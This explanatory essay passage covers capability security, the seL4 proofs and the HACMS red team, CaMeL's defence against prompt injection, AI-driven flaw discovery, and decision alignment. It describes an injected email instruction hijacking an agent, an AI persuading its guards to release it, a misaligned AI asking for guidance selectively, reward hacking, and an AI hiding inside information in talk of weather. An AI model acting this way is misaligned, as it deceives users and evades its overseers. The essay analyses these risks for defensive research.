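Alice can revoke access in a similar way. She creates a "caretaker", an object that forwards messages to Carol only while a switch is on. She gives Bob a reference to the caretaker instead of a direct reference to Carol, and keeps control of the switch herself. When Bob's job is finished, she turns the switch off. Bob still has his reference, but the caretaker no longer forwards messages to Carol. If Bob has passed the reference to Dave, Dave loses access at the same moment.

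Some researchers had claimed to prove that capability systems couldn't revoke access, although David Redell had published the caretaker in 1974. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, trace such claims to analyses that considered only which programs held which permissions and ignored what the programs did with them. In Miller's terms, permission is the right to use an object directly, while authority is the ability to affect it by any route. If Alice may write to the password file and writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority over the file without having permission to write to it. Similarly, Bob never had permission to use Carol directly, but he could affect her through the caretaker until Alice revoked that authority.

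The distinction affects how one checks that a system is safe. Let *A* be the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) such that *x* will ever be able to affect *y*. Computing *A* exactly is intractable, because it depends on everything the programs will do. An analyst can instead compute a larger set *T* by assuming that every program does everything its permissions allow. If (Bob, Carol) isn't in *T*, Bob can't affect Carol. But *T* rules out too much. It includes the possibility that the caretaker hands Bob a direct reference to Carol, which its code never does. Taking account of the code of a few well-understood objects gives a set *B* between the two:

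*A* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *T*.

Checking against *B* still never approves a dangerous arrangement, and it rejects fewer harmless ones. Its accuracy depends on how well the analyst understands those few objects.

If Carol replies to one of Bob's messages with a reference to herself, Bob can bypass the simple caretaker from then on. A "membrane" prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it, in either direction, in a new caretaker controlled by the same switch. Turning off the switch can't take back information that Bob has already read, such as a password.

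Miller also argues that limits at several levels multiply. Suppose a company gives each employee access to a tenth of its files, each employee gives a program access to a tenth of those, and the program gives each of its modules a tenth of that. A flaw in one module then exposes one file in a thousand. The figures are illustrative, and real flaws don't always stay within one module. Miller supports the principle with working software, including the programming language E and CapDesk, an experimental desktop built in E. This software shows that people can build such systems, but not how many attacks they would stop.

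### Purses and escrow

An object reference resembles property in that its holder can use it or pass it on. But passing on a reference copies it, so both parties can then use the object, whereas someone who sells a car no longer has it. Buyers must likewise no longer have their money after paying, or they could spend it twice.

In *Capability-Based Financial Instruments* (2000), Miller, Morningstar and Frantz argued that electronic trade would be impractical if every new kind of contract needed its own cryptographic protocol. They compared capabilities to the logic gates that let engineers design digital circuits without working out the electrical details each time. Their main example was a covered call option, which gives its holder the right to buy an asset that the seller has set aside. The contract coordinated five mutually suspicious parties without requiring its author to write any cryptography.

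The later JavaScript version starts with a purse, an object that holds a balance at a bank. Only the bank's mint can create purses with money in them. Suppose Alice's purse contains $100, Bob's contains $40, and Alice wants to buy something from Bob for $10.

1. Alice asks her purse to make a new, empty purse and moves $10 into it. Her main purse now holds $90.
2. She sends Bob a reference to the new purse along with her order.
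3. Bob asks his own purse to take a deposit of $10 from it.
4. The bank's code checks that the new purse belongs to the same bank and currency and contains at least $10. If so, it reduces that balance to zero and raises Bob's to $50.
5. Bob receives confirmation and delivers the goods.

The balances add up to $140 throughout. Alice may have kept a reference to the payment purse, but she can't use it to take money out once the purse is empty. If she sends a fake purse, the deposit will fail because the bank's code won't find that purse in its table. Bob therefore has to trust the bank but not Alice.

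Alice does have to trust Bob, who could keep the $10 and send nothing. An escrow agent removes this risk when both sides are trading electronic rights. Suppose Alice offers $10 for seven of Bob's shares. The agent tries to move her money into one temporary purse and his shares into another. If both transfers succeed, it sends the money to Bob and the shares to Alice. If either fails, or someone cancels before both have succeeded, it returns whatever it has collected.

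The agent doesn't need to know the bank or the share issuer beforehand, which makes it hard to choose the temporary purses. If it used Alice's purse to make the temporary purse for the money, she could supply a fake that reported a deposit without moving anything, and get the shares for free. If it used Bob's, he could supply a fake that stole her money. In Miller and colleagues' design, all genuine purses for a given currency at a given bank share the same purse-making function. The agent checks that Alice's purse and Bob's refer to the same function before using it. If they don't, the trade fails.

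Cancelling creates another opportunity to cheat. The agent waits for either successful transfers or a cancellation, whichever comes first. If a carelessly written agent treated any "successful" message as permission to trade, Alice could send one through the cancellation route before paying. The published code prevents this by turning every cancellation message into a failure.

The mint takes 20 lines of JavaScript and the exchange another 22. Miller and colleagues also describe a general-purpose host that runs contracts Alice and Bob write. Bob sends the host the contract's code and gives Alice a single-use token. Alice sends the host the token, the code she expects and the side she intends to take, and the host refuses to admit her if the code or the side differs from what Bob set up. She needs to trust the host to run code honestly, but she doesn't need to trust Bob's description of the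 contract.

These designs reduce the number of parties who have to be trustworthy, though not to zero. In explaining the escrow exchange, Miller and colleagues assume that the bank, the share issuer and the agent are honest, and consider cheating only by Alice and Bob. They acknowledge that a full analysis would cover every combination of honest and dishonest parties. In 2013 they were still building part of the platform, including the component that would let contracts survive a server crash.

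### Why a secure layer needs a secure base

A programmer can't make an insecure computer safe by writing an interpreter for a secure language and running everything important inside it. Any general-purpose programming language can run an interpreter for any other, but this ability to calculate doesn't provide security. *Markets and Computation* explains that "security rests on inabilities", such as the inability to read another object's memory, and an interpreter can't take abilities away from the system beneath it.

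Suppose two programs, a purse and a shop, run inside a secure interpreter that lets each access the other's data only by sending messages. A third program runs outside the interpreter, directly on a machine that lets any program write to any part of memory. Because the interpreter's rules don't apply to it, the third program can find the purse's balance in memory and change it from $10 to $1 million without sending the purse a message.

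The interpreter still protects the purse and the shop from each other, and if it is well made, it also keeps them from harming the rest of the machine. But it offers no protection from programs at or below its own level. This is the technical reason Peterson and colleagues want to replace the foundations of today's computers instead of adding another layer of protection on top. Verified systems such as the seL4 kernel are among the candidates.

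### Capability designs for language-model agents

Language-model agents are vulnerable to a new form of the confused deputy problem. An agent that manages someone's email has permission to read and send messages on her behalf, and it also reads text from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides instructions in that text, such as a request to forward her private messages to him. If the agent obeys, it uses its access to her mailbox for someone who has none. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, compares such agents to Hardy's compiler and proposes capabilities as the remedy.

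Separate references for statistics and debugging output were enough for the compiler because its code already distinguished the two. The agent's language model, however, receives its user's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of text and may mistake one for the other. If the model holds capabilities to both the mailbox and the outgoing mail server, an injected instruction can still cause it to use them, so something outside the model has to separate instructions from data.

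Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system called CaMeL that does this. Suppose a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested, and says that his address and the document's name are in her meeting notes. One language model sees her request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the name, fetches the document and sends it. A second model extracts the two details from the notes but has no access to tools. An ordinary interpreter, which isn't a language model, runs the program.

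If the notes contain an instruction to forward every file to a stranger, the instruction reaches only the second model, which can't send anything, and the program's steps don't change. But an attacker could still do damage by replacing Bob's address in the notes with his own. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before the interpreter sends the document, it checks these labels against a security policy. If the address came from an untrusted source and its owner isn't allowed to read the document, the interpreter can stop or ask the user.

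CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they differ from the references in Miller's work. A reference lets its holder do something, while a CaMeL label is attached to a piece of data and limits where that data may go. In both approaches, a rule outside the program's own judgement determines what the program can do.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, such as managing email and making bank payments, that includes prompt injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantees cover only what the policies forbid, so a careless policy can still permit a harmful action.

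The size of that drawback probably depends heavily on the kind of work. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps follow from the request, but it works poorly when the agent must read something to find out what to do next, as when a user asks it to deal with whatever her manager's latest email requires. The model that plans the steps can't see the email, and letting it do so would expose it to attacks again. Frequent requests for approval are another drawback, since a user who sees too many may start accepting them without reading them.

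### Harm within the access granted

Even when its limits are perfectly enforced, a program can misuse the access it was given. Miller's restricted Solitaire can't read the player's email, but it can show her a false score. The copying program with two references can fill bar.txt with nonsense. An email assistant under CaMeL can be tricked into giving its user a false summary of a message, because doing so need not involve any forbidden action.

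The rules also do not cover some leaks. Two programs with no references to each other may still communicate if one keeps the processor busy in a pattern the other can detect by timing its own work. Miller sets such covert channels aside and considers only the effects programs have by sending messages.

Least authority also gives less protection as tasks become broader, because broader tasks require more access. A program that copies one file needs only two references, but an AI system that runs a company's finances needs the company's accounts, its contracts and the ability to make payments, and could do a great deal of damage with them. Least authority also doesn't ensure that a program uses its access well. A travel-booking agent given a capability to a purse containing $500 can't spend more than that, but it can still spend the $500 on a poor ticket because the seller pays it a commission.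 Preventing that takes incentives or monitoring.

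## Whether secure foundations would hold against superhuman attackers

Least authority restrains an AI only if the AI can't break the system that enforces the limits. Peterson and colleagues expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly, so confining the first one wouldn't be enough. Other AGIs would be unconfined, and only the defences of the systems they met would hold them to agreed rules. In their 2017 paper, they argue that some defences would hold however intelligent the attacker, because a proof of security doesn't depend on who attacks. A system proved secure before AGI arrives would therefore stay secure afterwards.

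Chess illustrates the reasoning. A bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, however skilled the player, because bishops move only diagonally. But this proof covers only legal moves. It doesn't stop a player from picking up the bishop and putting it on a black square, or from talking her opponent into changing the rules. Most objections to the 2017 claim concern similar ways around the rules, through hardware, other software or people.

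### What the seL4 proofs establish

The paper's main example is seL4, a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, and microkernels keep it as small as possible by running drivers, file systems and networking as ordinary programs. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). Programs on seL4 can use memory and communication channels only through capabilities.

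The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes four machine-checked results, though not every version of the kernel has all of them:

- The kernel's C code behaves exactly as a formal specification describes.
- The machine code that the processor runs behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it.
- The kernel prevents a program from changing another program's data without permission (integrity), interfering with its access to resources (availability) or learning its information (confidentiality).
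- A correctly described system starts up with the permissions its designer intended.

The integrity result shows why the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter. Let *W* be the set of memory locations that the access policy lets a component change. In simplified form, the theorem states that no program the component might run ever changes a location outside *W*. This includes programs that only a superintelligence could write. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, describes a companion theorem that no component can ever gain more authority than the policy allows, so the attacker can't enlarge *W* either.

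The kernel's record supports the proofs. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the team completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unproved code in the kernel, including its startup code. Since both kinds of code come from one project, careful programming alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

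Proofs take a lot of work, however. The first one took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser estimates that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If a mainstream operating system needed a specification a thousand times as long, the same method would take about 11 million person-years. Dividing the system into modules would reduce that figure, but the practical approach is to prove a small core and use it to contain everything else.

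Even the seL4 kernel is only partly verified. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors are now complete. However, most modern computers have several processor cores, and Heiser notes that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single core.

### What the red team tested

Peterson and colleagues also cite an attack exercise that seL4 withstood, which was part of HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that a red team of professional security testers attacked a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, and easily took remote control of both. Researchers and Boeing engineers then rebuilt the software, and the red team attacked again at the end of each of three 18-month phases.

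The rebuilt mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for camera software on an ordinary Linux system. The testers had the source code and documentation, and had attended design meetings. They could run their own programs with full control of the camera partition, yet they never disrupted either vehicle. In February 2017 the helicopter flew under such an attack with a safety pilot on board, who didn't touch the controls.

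The exercise tested containment. It didn't measure how hard the camera partition was to break into, because the testers already controlled that partition. The worst they could do from there was send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received. The researchers proved several properties of the whole vehicle, including protection against unauthenticated messages, but they did not prove that the vehicle was secure overall. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a threat that the HACMS approach doesn't stop by itself.

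The testers were also human and had limited time. Their failure suggests that the designers hadn't overlooked any obvious weakness, but only the proofs could show that a superintelligence would fail too.

### Hardware flaws and timing

The proofs describe a mathematical model of a computer. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where a real machine could differ from that model. The processor must work as the model predicts and must be free of tampering. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel must also be correct. The developers review both by hand.

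The seL4 proofs assume that devices able to write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved, which could matter a great deal for AI. Most AI models run on graphics processors or similar chips, which normally have such access. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict it, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists this unit among the features not yet covered by any verified configuration. A computer running a large AI model on seL4 would therefore depend on unproved parts to control how the model's chips access memory.

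A manufacturer could also build a hidden flaw, or trap door, into a chip. Peterson and colleagues thought it likely that the US National Security Agency had already ordered Intel and AMD to do this. They inferred this from the agency's orders to software companies and had no documented case. They conceded that no existing proof about software could defend against such a flaw.

As a remedy, Peterson and colleagues propose an open-source processor design with its own security proof. An owner would load it onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured after it leaves the factory. Software would arrange the processor's parts at random on each chip, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't know where any part would be. Tampering extensive enough to corrupt most copies would be visible under an electron microscope. But the processor would perform at least ten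 times worse than an ordinary chip, and they call it "hopelessly unadoptable".

The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the hardware model, which leaves out how long operations take. A program may be able to infer something about its neighbours from delays in its own work, and a more intelligent program could presumably infer more. The integrity proof doesn't depend on the absence of timing channels, but learning a secret often gives a program authority. References between machines are unguessable strings, so a program that inferred one from timing could use the object it refers to without breaking any of the kernel's rules. Heiser reports that work on timing channels is under way.

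Peterson and colleagues are right that, to the degree a system is formally secure, its security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. But looking for places where a machine departs from its formal model is scientific research, and a superintelligence would probably be very good at it.

### Wrong specifications and unproved software

A program can match its specification and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a bank's specification requires that no payment exceed the payer's balance but doesn't require the amount to be positive. A customer could then take $100 from her neighbour by "paying" him −$100, even if the program had been proved to match its specification. The seL4 team reduced this risk by proving security properties of the specification. Heiser notes that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

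The kernel also doesn't make the programs that run on it correct. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, writes in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

The helicopter avoided much of this difficulty because its designers fixed in advance which components could communicate. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns that the method gives diminishing returns if the connections between components change while the system runs, or if security depends on many large trusted components. Both conditions would probably hold in an agoric system, where programs constantly hire one another and pass on references. The kernel's theorems would still be true, but the policy might have to allow so many connections that it ruled out little.

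Peterson and colleagues reply that people should prove more of the software and combine proofs with other safeguards. Extending proofs does uncover mistakes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) credits new proofs with exposing several of the issues that developers fixed that July. For the next version, the foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting further issues in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, but didn't state whether an AI model had found them. The location of these issues fits the 2017 claim but is weak evidence for it, because the audit concentrated on those parts.

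### Persuading the people in charge

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence confined to a secure computer and limited to text communication might still persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and colleagues couldn't rule this out but wrote that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us". They suggested experiments to measure this gullibility before AGI arrived.

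Their judgement presumably rests on experience with human persuaders. That may be a poor guide to an AI more intelligent than any of them.

If a weaker AI system talked its guards into releasing it during an experiment, the 2017 reply would fail. But an experiment in which the guards refused wouldn't rule out the danger, because a more capable system might still persuade them.

One precaution is to require several people to approve any dangerous step. If each of three people would wrongly approve 10% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly approve only once in 1,000 attempts on average. But an argument that persuades one person may also persuade the others, and an AI could make many attempts.

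Persuasion is a larger problem for the Foresight proposal than for Bostrom's confined AI. Peterson and colleagues envisage AIs that would negotiate every day with people who hold capabilities and are entitled to pass them on. If an AI persuaded someone to hand over access to her accounts, seL4 would correctly allow the transfer.

### Why insecure systems stay in use

Even a perfect design protects people only if they use it. Peterson and colleagues write that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. The obstacle is a software industry worth trillions of dollars, built on foundations that nobody can make secure. Their rule of thumb is that a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure alternative is unlikely to spread.

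Peterson and colleagues use the joke that a hiker doesn't have to outrun the bear, only the other hikers, to explain the problem. Attackers prefer large targets, so a small company can follow the usual practices and spend its money on the product. Once it is large enough to attract attackers, it can afford to manage its weaknesses without removing them. They doubt that a disaster would change this, because people fall back on familiar methods in an emergency.

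Heiser's account suggests that speed isn't the main barrier to using seL4, which he says sets the benchmark for microkernel performance. But seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Most of the successful products so far have come from teams that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Newer systems such as LionsOS supply these missing parts.

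Peterson and colleagues propose to overcome entrenchment by "genetic takeover", a term from biology. The new system grows inside the old one and works alongside it until people can gradually move across. Personal computers, for example, began by doing different jobs from mainframes and eventually took over most of the mainframes' jobs. Similarly, building codes can require owners to strengthen buildings against earthquakes during other renovations, so a whole city doesn't have to be demolished.

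Boeing's helicopter shows how a secure system could take over from an insecure one on a single machine. The engineers first ran the existing Linux software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then divided the software among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the critical parts as small separate programs. The camera software could stay on Linux because it no longer had to be trustworthy.

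seL4 has since reached some commercial products. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in mass-produced electric cars since 2024. But a carmaker chooses all the software in its own product, whereas replacing the foundations of ordinary computers would require thousands of companies to cooperate. Peterson and colleagues considered the US electricity grid the most urgent place to start.

### Blockchains and the DAO

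Peterson and colleagues hoped that the pressure on blockchains would produce secure software. Ethereum works as a single virtual computer that many participants run redundantly. A large majority of them would have to misbehave openly to falsify its results. Programs on it handle money directly, and theft victims have no other recourse. Insecure programs should therefore fail early and visibly, leaving secure ones that could start a genetic takeover.

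This kind of trustworthiness greatly reduces performance. The 2017 paper estimates that the secure FPGA processor has a tenth of the performance of an ordinary chip, and that Ethereum has at most 1/10,000 of the performance of that processor. Ethereum therefore has at most 1/100,000 of the performance of ordinary computing, which may be acceptable for recording a payment but not for running an AI model.

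The DAO (Decentralized Autonomous Organization), an investment fund in the form of an Ethereum program, became the test case in 2016. It passed an initial code review, but attackers then exploited a known bug and took about $60 million worth of Ether, Ethereum's currency. Peterson and colleagues blame the program because Ethereum had worked as designed. They argue that the program needed more review or, preferably, a formal proof like those that already existed for larger programs such as seL4.

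Ethereum's participants responded with a "hard fork", a software change that created a version of the system in which the theft hadn't happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because it broke the principle that nobody can override a contract once it is running. That principle would be less attractive if the thief were an AI that had found a flaw in a contract millions of people relied on, because the power to reverse the theft would then be a safeguard.

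The DAO also raises doubts about how well hostile conditions select for secure programs, since it collected a fortune before its weakness became public. Peterson and colleagues expect both adversarial testing of this kind and formal proofs to yield software that is secure against AGI. But a contract's record of surviving ten years of attacks doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker more intelligent than those it has faced. Proofs are attractive because their guarantees don't depend on the attacker's intelligence.

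### Automated discovery of flaws

In 2017 governments were stockpiling software flaws. Peterson and colleagues predicted a more dangerous kind of attack, in which software would analyse its target and find new flaws during the attack. They expected this to arrive before AGI and thought existing systems would not survive it. Peterson warned in an interview that year that automated hacking could rapidly take down computers around the world.

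AI systems can now find software flaws on their own. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had reached the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic and its partners have identified more than 10,000 serious flaws in critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*.

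The improvement between models was abrupt. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* describes a test in which each model made 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and an earlier Anthropic model succeeded twice. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody has independently replicated it. The test also removed the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web content from the rest of the computer, so it gives little indication of how well isolation, the kind of defence Peterson and colleagues favour, would have held up.

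*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, objected that Anthropic had published successes without showing how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Later figures from Anthropic (2026) partly answer this. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of the candidate flaws reported by Anthropic's models (6,376 of almost 38,000), and had judged 94% of those valid.

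The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that performance on its cyber tasks was ahead of the earlier trend.

The prediction that existing systems would collapse has not come true so far. Defenders have the same tools, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to major software companies and open-source developers so they could find flaws before attackers did. But repairs have fallen far behind. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to 680 open-source projects by November, it knew of patches for only 629, about 12%. A patch also protects only users who install it. Anthropic says human review is the main limit on how quickly it can report flaws.

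Patching leaves the old foundations in place and removes one flaw at a time, without showing how many remain. AI may eventually make replacing them easier too. Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify small components once seL4 isolates them. No one yet knows whether such tools could handle larger programs or reduce the years of expert work that a proof like seL4's requires.

Peterson and colleagues thought the attacks they predicted would have one benefit, because insecure systems of every size would finally start to fail early. But they also thought that if the attacks destroyed enough of the world's software before a secure replacement was ready, people would have to build that replacement during a severe decline in computing and possibly in the economy.

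## Six techniques for aligning an agent's decisions with a request

A program could do a job badly without exceeding its access, even on a computer that nobody could break into. *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (Miller and Tulloh, 2016) treats this as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal makes a request, the agent is supposed to carry it out, and either may be a human or a program. The paper describes both economies and large pieces of software as networks of such requests.

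Economists and programmers have studied these requests almost separately. Economists expect human agents to have their own interests, so they write about contracts and incentives. Outside computer security, programmers mostly assume software is harmless and try to prevent mistakes. Miller and Tulloh think each field has techniques the other could use.

### The human and software versions

Miller and Tulloh (2017), in slides also titled *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, define decision alignment as a principal's use of tools to make an agent's decisions and actions more likely to align with the principal's. They list six tools, each with a human and a software version.

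| Technique | Between people | Between programs |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Trademarks, records of who has handled a product | Accepting code only from trusted developers |
| Inspect its internals | Accounting controls | Formal proofs, public review of open-source code |
| Allow only certain actions | Laws and contracts | Least authority |
| Explain the request | A shared language | A clearly defined interface |
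| Reward cooperation | Pay and prices | Scores that a learning system maximizes, payments in an agoric system |
| Monitor effects | Reviews, complaints, word of mouth | Tests and error checks |

Accounting controls count as inspection because they concern how an organization is built. If a bank separates the staff who trade from the staff who record the trades, some kinds of fraud require two people to conspire. Barings, a British bank, let its trader Nick Leeson do both jobs, and he hid the losses that ruined the bank.

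### Hiring an AI purchasing agent

Maria owns a café and wants an AI agent to buy 100 kg of coffee beans for no more than $2,000. Any of the six techniques could fail if she relied on it alone.

| Technique | What Maria does | How it could fail | What would cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Picks an agent with good reviews | It behaves well on small orders and cheats on a large one | Allow: cap each payment |
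| Inspect | Pays an expert to read its code | The expert overlooks a fault | Monitor: run test orders first |
| Allow | Gives it access to $2,000 and nothing else | It wastes the $2,000 | Reward: pay its fee only if the beans are good |
| Explain | Asks for 100 kg of arabica beans | It buys arabica beans that are two years old | Monitor: taste a sample before accepting |
| Reward | Pays a share of any savings | It buys the cheapest beans on the market | Allow: limit it to suppliers she trusts |
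| Monitor | Checks the delivery | The seller already has her money | Allow: hold the payment in escrow |

Miller and Tulloh work out the combination of rewards and limits most fully. Suppose the company that runs the agent keeps 10% of whatever the agent saves, and has designed the agent to maximize that income. Good beans from Maria's usual suppliers cost $1,800, which earns the company $20. Stale beans from an unknown seller cost $1,000, which earns it $100. Maria could design a more elaborate fee that depends on quality, but limiting the agent to her three usual suppliers is simpler. The agent could still harm Maria by ordering the wrong roast, but the company would gain nothing from it.

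This makes least authority more practical. Taken literally, the principle would allow only the one correct purchase, and Maria would have to find that purchase herself to specify it. Miller and Tulloh say the limits only need to exclude actions that harm the principal and benefit the agent, so ordinary mistakes can remain possible.

Inspection and testing also complement each other. In an example from Miller and Tulloh, a loop that runs one step too far looks fine to a reader but fails the simplest tests. An instruction that takes effect only when a variable equals 72,374,928 passes all the tests, but a reader would wonder why it was there.

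Both checks become much weaker against someone trying to hide a fault. In his 2007 dissertation on voting machines, Ka-Ping Yee considered a programmer who wants to rig an election. Reviewers examined about 400 lines of deliberately simple code, with a written justification for each line. The code contained three malicious bugs, and none of the reviewers, who included Miller, found all three. A large language model is far harder to check because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote or justified individually.

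Peterson and colleagues claim that this approach doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, so it would also work for AGI. That is plausible for limits on what an agent can do, where a proof may hold against any attacker, but much less plausible for the other five techniques. A more intelligent agent would probably be better at building a good reputation, hiding faults from inspectors, exploiting vague requests and impressing whoever checks its work.

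### How this differs from value alignment

When someone sends her father a present by courier, she and the courier need to share only the request to deliver a package to an address. She can leave the truck and route to the courier, who doesn't have to know why she is sending the present or care about her father.

Value alignment would try to make the courier want what is good for people, whereas decision alignment requires only that he deliver this package acceptably, whatever else he wants. Decision alignment therefore avoids the question of which values an AI should have, but it protects only the principal. If she sends her father a bomb, a courier who delivers it promptly has met her request perfectly, so other people need separate protection.

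### Incomplete contracts

Even a narrow request has to convey what is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this difficulty to writing a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. If just 30 independent yes-or-no circumstances mattered, the contract would have to cover more than a billion combinations.

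Real contracts leave most of this out. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour. They call errors in these rules "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

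Their main example is a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it loses no points for breaking the vase. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around it, because law and custom in effect add a term to her contract. She knows her employer might charge her for the vase, dismiss her or tell others about it, and she would feel guilty or ashamed.

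Programming "don't break vases" into the robot would solve little. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to work out what the surrounding community would expect, as the worker does. Language models trained on human writing can probably supply many of these unwritten terms. But the worker also has a reason to follow the community's norms, and knowing the norms doesn't by itself give an AI system such a reason.

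Stronger rewards may make the gaps worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Maria might likewise do better to pay a flat fee, because savings are easier to measure than flavour.

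### Faked cooperation and hidden messages

Shame works partly because people are bad at hiding it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from the online text of *Gaming the Future*, argues that human cooperation depends on people's limited ability to fake their motives. It predicts that AIs that feel the cost of wrongdoing as people do will be difficult to build, and calls the prospect of agents with an unlimited ability to fake "frightening".

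An AI's willingness to ask for human guidance might be a sign of good alignment, because a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a badly aligned system could ask often about choices where it already agrees with people, and make its other choices without asking.

AIs can also hide information in ordinary text, a practice called steganography. The Foresight Institute describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave investment advice. It had unfavourable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. Human readers found the answer cryptic, but a second AI worked out the bad news and based its investment advice on it. The study shows that AIs can send such messages, but not how often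 they would do so without encouragement.

Limiting an agent's actions doesn't stop it from leaking information through a permitted channel. If Maria's agent knows she would pay $2,000, it could reveal this to a seller's agent in a polite remark about delivery. She could keep the figure in a separate program that only accepts or rejects finished offers. Her agent would then have less to leak, although it could learn something from each rejection.

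Inspection would help more if people could read an AI's real strategy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, write that in ordinary games an agent's policy is a black box, whether it is contained in the model's internal activity or in a long chain of written reasoning. They studied games in which the model instead writes a program to act for it, and other players can read that program.

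They first tested whether language models could understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game in Axelrod's tournament, and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and telltale class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

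In a second experiment, language models wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after seeing their opponents' code. Only models instructed to deceive wrote feints into their programs, and they didn't score substantially more than their opponents. That is mildly encouraging, but the method makes only the program readable, not the model's reasons for writing it.

### Programs that can read each other's code

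Defecting is not always the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if the players are programs that can read each other's code first. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a difference of one character ends the cooperation.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analysed a more flexible program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

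Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This outcome is hard to predict because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

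The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let *p* be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". DUPOC's code guarantees that

if *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p* is true.

If a proof system can prove this conditional statement for all large *k*, then by the theorem it can also prove *p* for all large *k*. Each program then finds a proof of *p*, the prediction of cooperation, and cooperates because of it.

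The same logic can produce mutual defection. For large *k*, two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the theory by computer and established that when the two types meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

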